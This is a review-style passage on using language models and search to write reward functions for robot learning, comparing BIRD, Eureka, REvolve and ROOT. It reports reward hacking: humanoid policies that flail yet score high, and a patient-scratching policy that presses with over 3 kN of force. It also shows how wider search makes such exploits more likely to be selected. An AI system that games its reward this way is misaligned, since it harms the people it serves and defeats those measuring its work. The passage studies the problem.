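Of 67 learned policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The scripted policy that hopped backwards had earned about as much. Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural, and they agreed less about naturalness than about task completion. But these humanoids flailed wildly, and 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible.

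A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's second reward, which is based on human preferences. Using this second reward in the search could have revealed the problem, but the search used the reference reward.

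A judge that watches videos might have missed it too, because force is hard to see. The vision-language model's ratings were also least accurate for the best policies. On a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings of high-scoring policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. Such a judge becomes less useful for choosing between policies as they improve.

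### Whether search can replace hand design

The BIRD researchers see a parallel with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods using more computing tend to overtake those built on human intuition. Several of their own ideas for improving the search made little difference, and they found the two best methods by trying out combinations. But they expect stronger search to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless the search also measures naturalness.

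Suppose one candidate reward in 20 leads to a policy that exploits a flaw in the fitness measure and outscores every policy that doesn't. An engineer who tries one reward has a 5% chance of encountering the exploit, and may notice it when watching the robot. A search that tries 40 independent candidates has an 87% chance of finding the exploit, and if it does, it will select it because it scores highest.

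The evidence supports letting a search choose the reward's terms and weights when success is easy to check, as it is for pressing a button. The results support sceptics of this approach for tasks such as walking or helping a patient, where the search found behaviours that scored high but that people would not accept. Trying more candidate rewards would not have corrected the measure used to score them.

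In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection to Eureka, that anyone who can write a good fitness measure could just as easily write a good reward. This claim is too strong for a task like pressing a button, where checking success is easier than shaping a reward, but it is more convincing for driving, where a good fitness measure would have to cover comfort, caution and much else.

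### Adding people and demonstrations to the loop

Hazra and colleagues therefore use people to measure fitness. Evaluators watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better policy. An Elo rating, as in chess, turns these choices into a score for each reward. Evaluators also tick boxes to mark which aspects of the behaviour are good and which need work, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it writes new rewards.

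In REvolve, GPT-4 either changes one term of a reward or combines terms from two. The rewards are kept in separate groups, and a new one joins its group only if it scores at least the group's average. A reward can therefore survive without being the best, whereas Eureka discards all but one. Hazra and colleagues report that REvolve outperformed Eureka in simulated driving, humanoid walking and hand manipulation. BIRD's comparison replaced the human judgments with benchmark scores, so REvolve's good results there are evidence for its search method, not for human feedback.

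People can judge a robot's behavior without reading its reward code, but the code may still do something unexpected. In one printed example, GPT-4 combines a speed term from one driving reward with a collision penalty of 100 from another. The last line of the code then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so a collision can't reduce the reward for that step by more than 2.

Ma and colleagues tried a simpler form of human feedback with Eureka, in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change. A large majority of 20 other people preferred the resulting policy to the best one trained without human feedback. It ran slightly slower, but its gait was steadier and looked safer.

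Automated feedback on videos has also led to behaviour that people prefer, but by a smaller margin. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward it has tried in a tree, together with a video model's comments on the resulting behaviour, so the search can return to an earlier version when a revision makes things worse. People preferred its policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

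People can demonstrate behavior that they find hard to describe. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe an earlier method, ELEMENTAL, in which a model writes reward features that specify what to measure, and inverse reinforcement learning uses visual demonstrations to help determine their weights. But if no feature recorded force, a demonstration of gentle scratching would not teach a robot to limit its force.

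The BIRD researchers tried using demonstrations to check rewards before training. For some of their combinations, the software used each candidate reward to score a scripted expert and a policy that moved at random, and was set to reject the candidate unless the expert scored higher. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped the check. Almost any plausible reward will score an expert above random movement, but it may still score a flailing robot above both.
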